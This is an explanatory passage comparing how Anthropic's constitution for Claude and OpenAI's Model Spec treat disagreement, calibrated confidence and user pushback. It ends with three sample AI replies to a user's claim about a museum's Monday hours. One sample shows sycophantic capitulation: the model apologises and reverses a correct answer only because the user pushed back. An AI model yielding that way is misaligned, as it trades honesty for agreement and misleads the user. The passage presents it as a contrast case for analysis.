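The constitution allows Claude to do what a user asks while saying that it disagrees. It also says that Claude's final reply shouldn't contradict the reasoning that led to it, so if Claude estimates a 31% chance that it is wrong, its reply shouldn't sound certain. But the honesty section has no formula for weighing an objection, and it doesn't require Claude to state percentages.

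Mowshowitz sees the two documents as broadly different, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character. Their aims for handling pushback are close. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic likewise warns in its online introduction to the constitution that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document's ideals.

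### Three replies to one objection

The local user has just written, "I live nearby, and I'm fairly sure it's closed on Mondays." A model that holds might reply:

"The museum is open on Mondays."

A model that yields might reply:

"You're right, and I apologise for the mistake. The museum is closed on Mondays."

A graded model might reply:

"I still think it's open on Mondays, but I'm now about 70% sure instead of 90%. You live nearby, so you may know about a change that I don't. I'd phone before you go."
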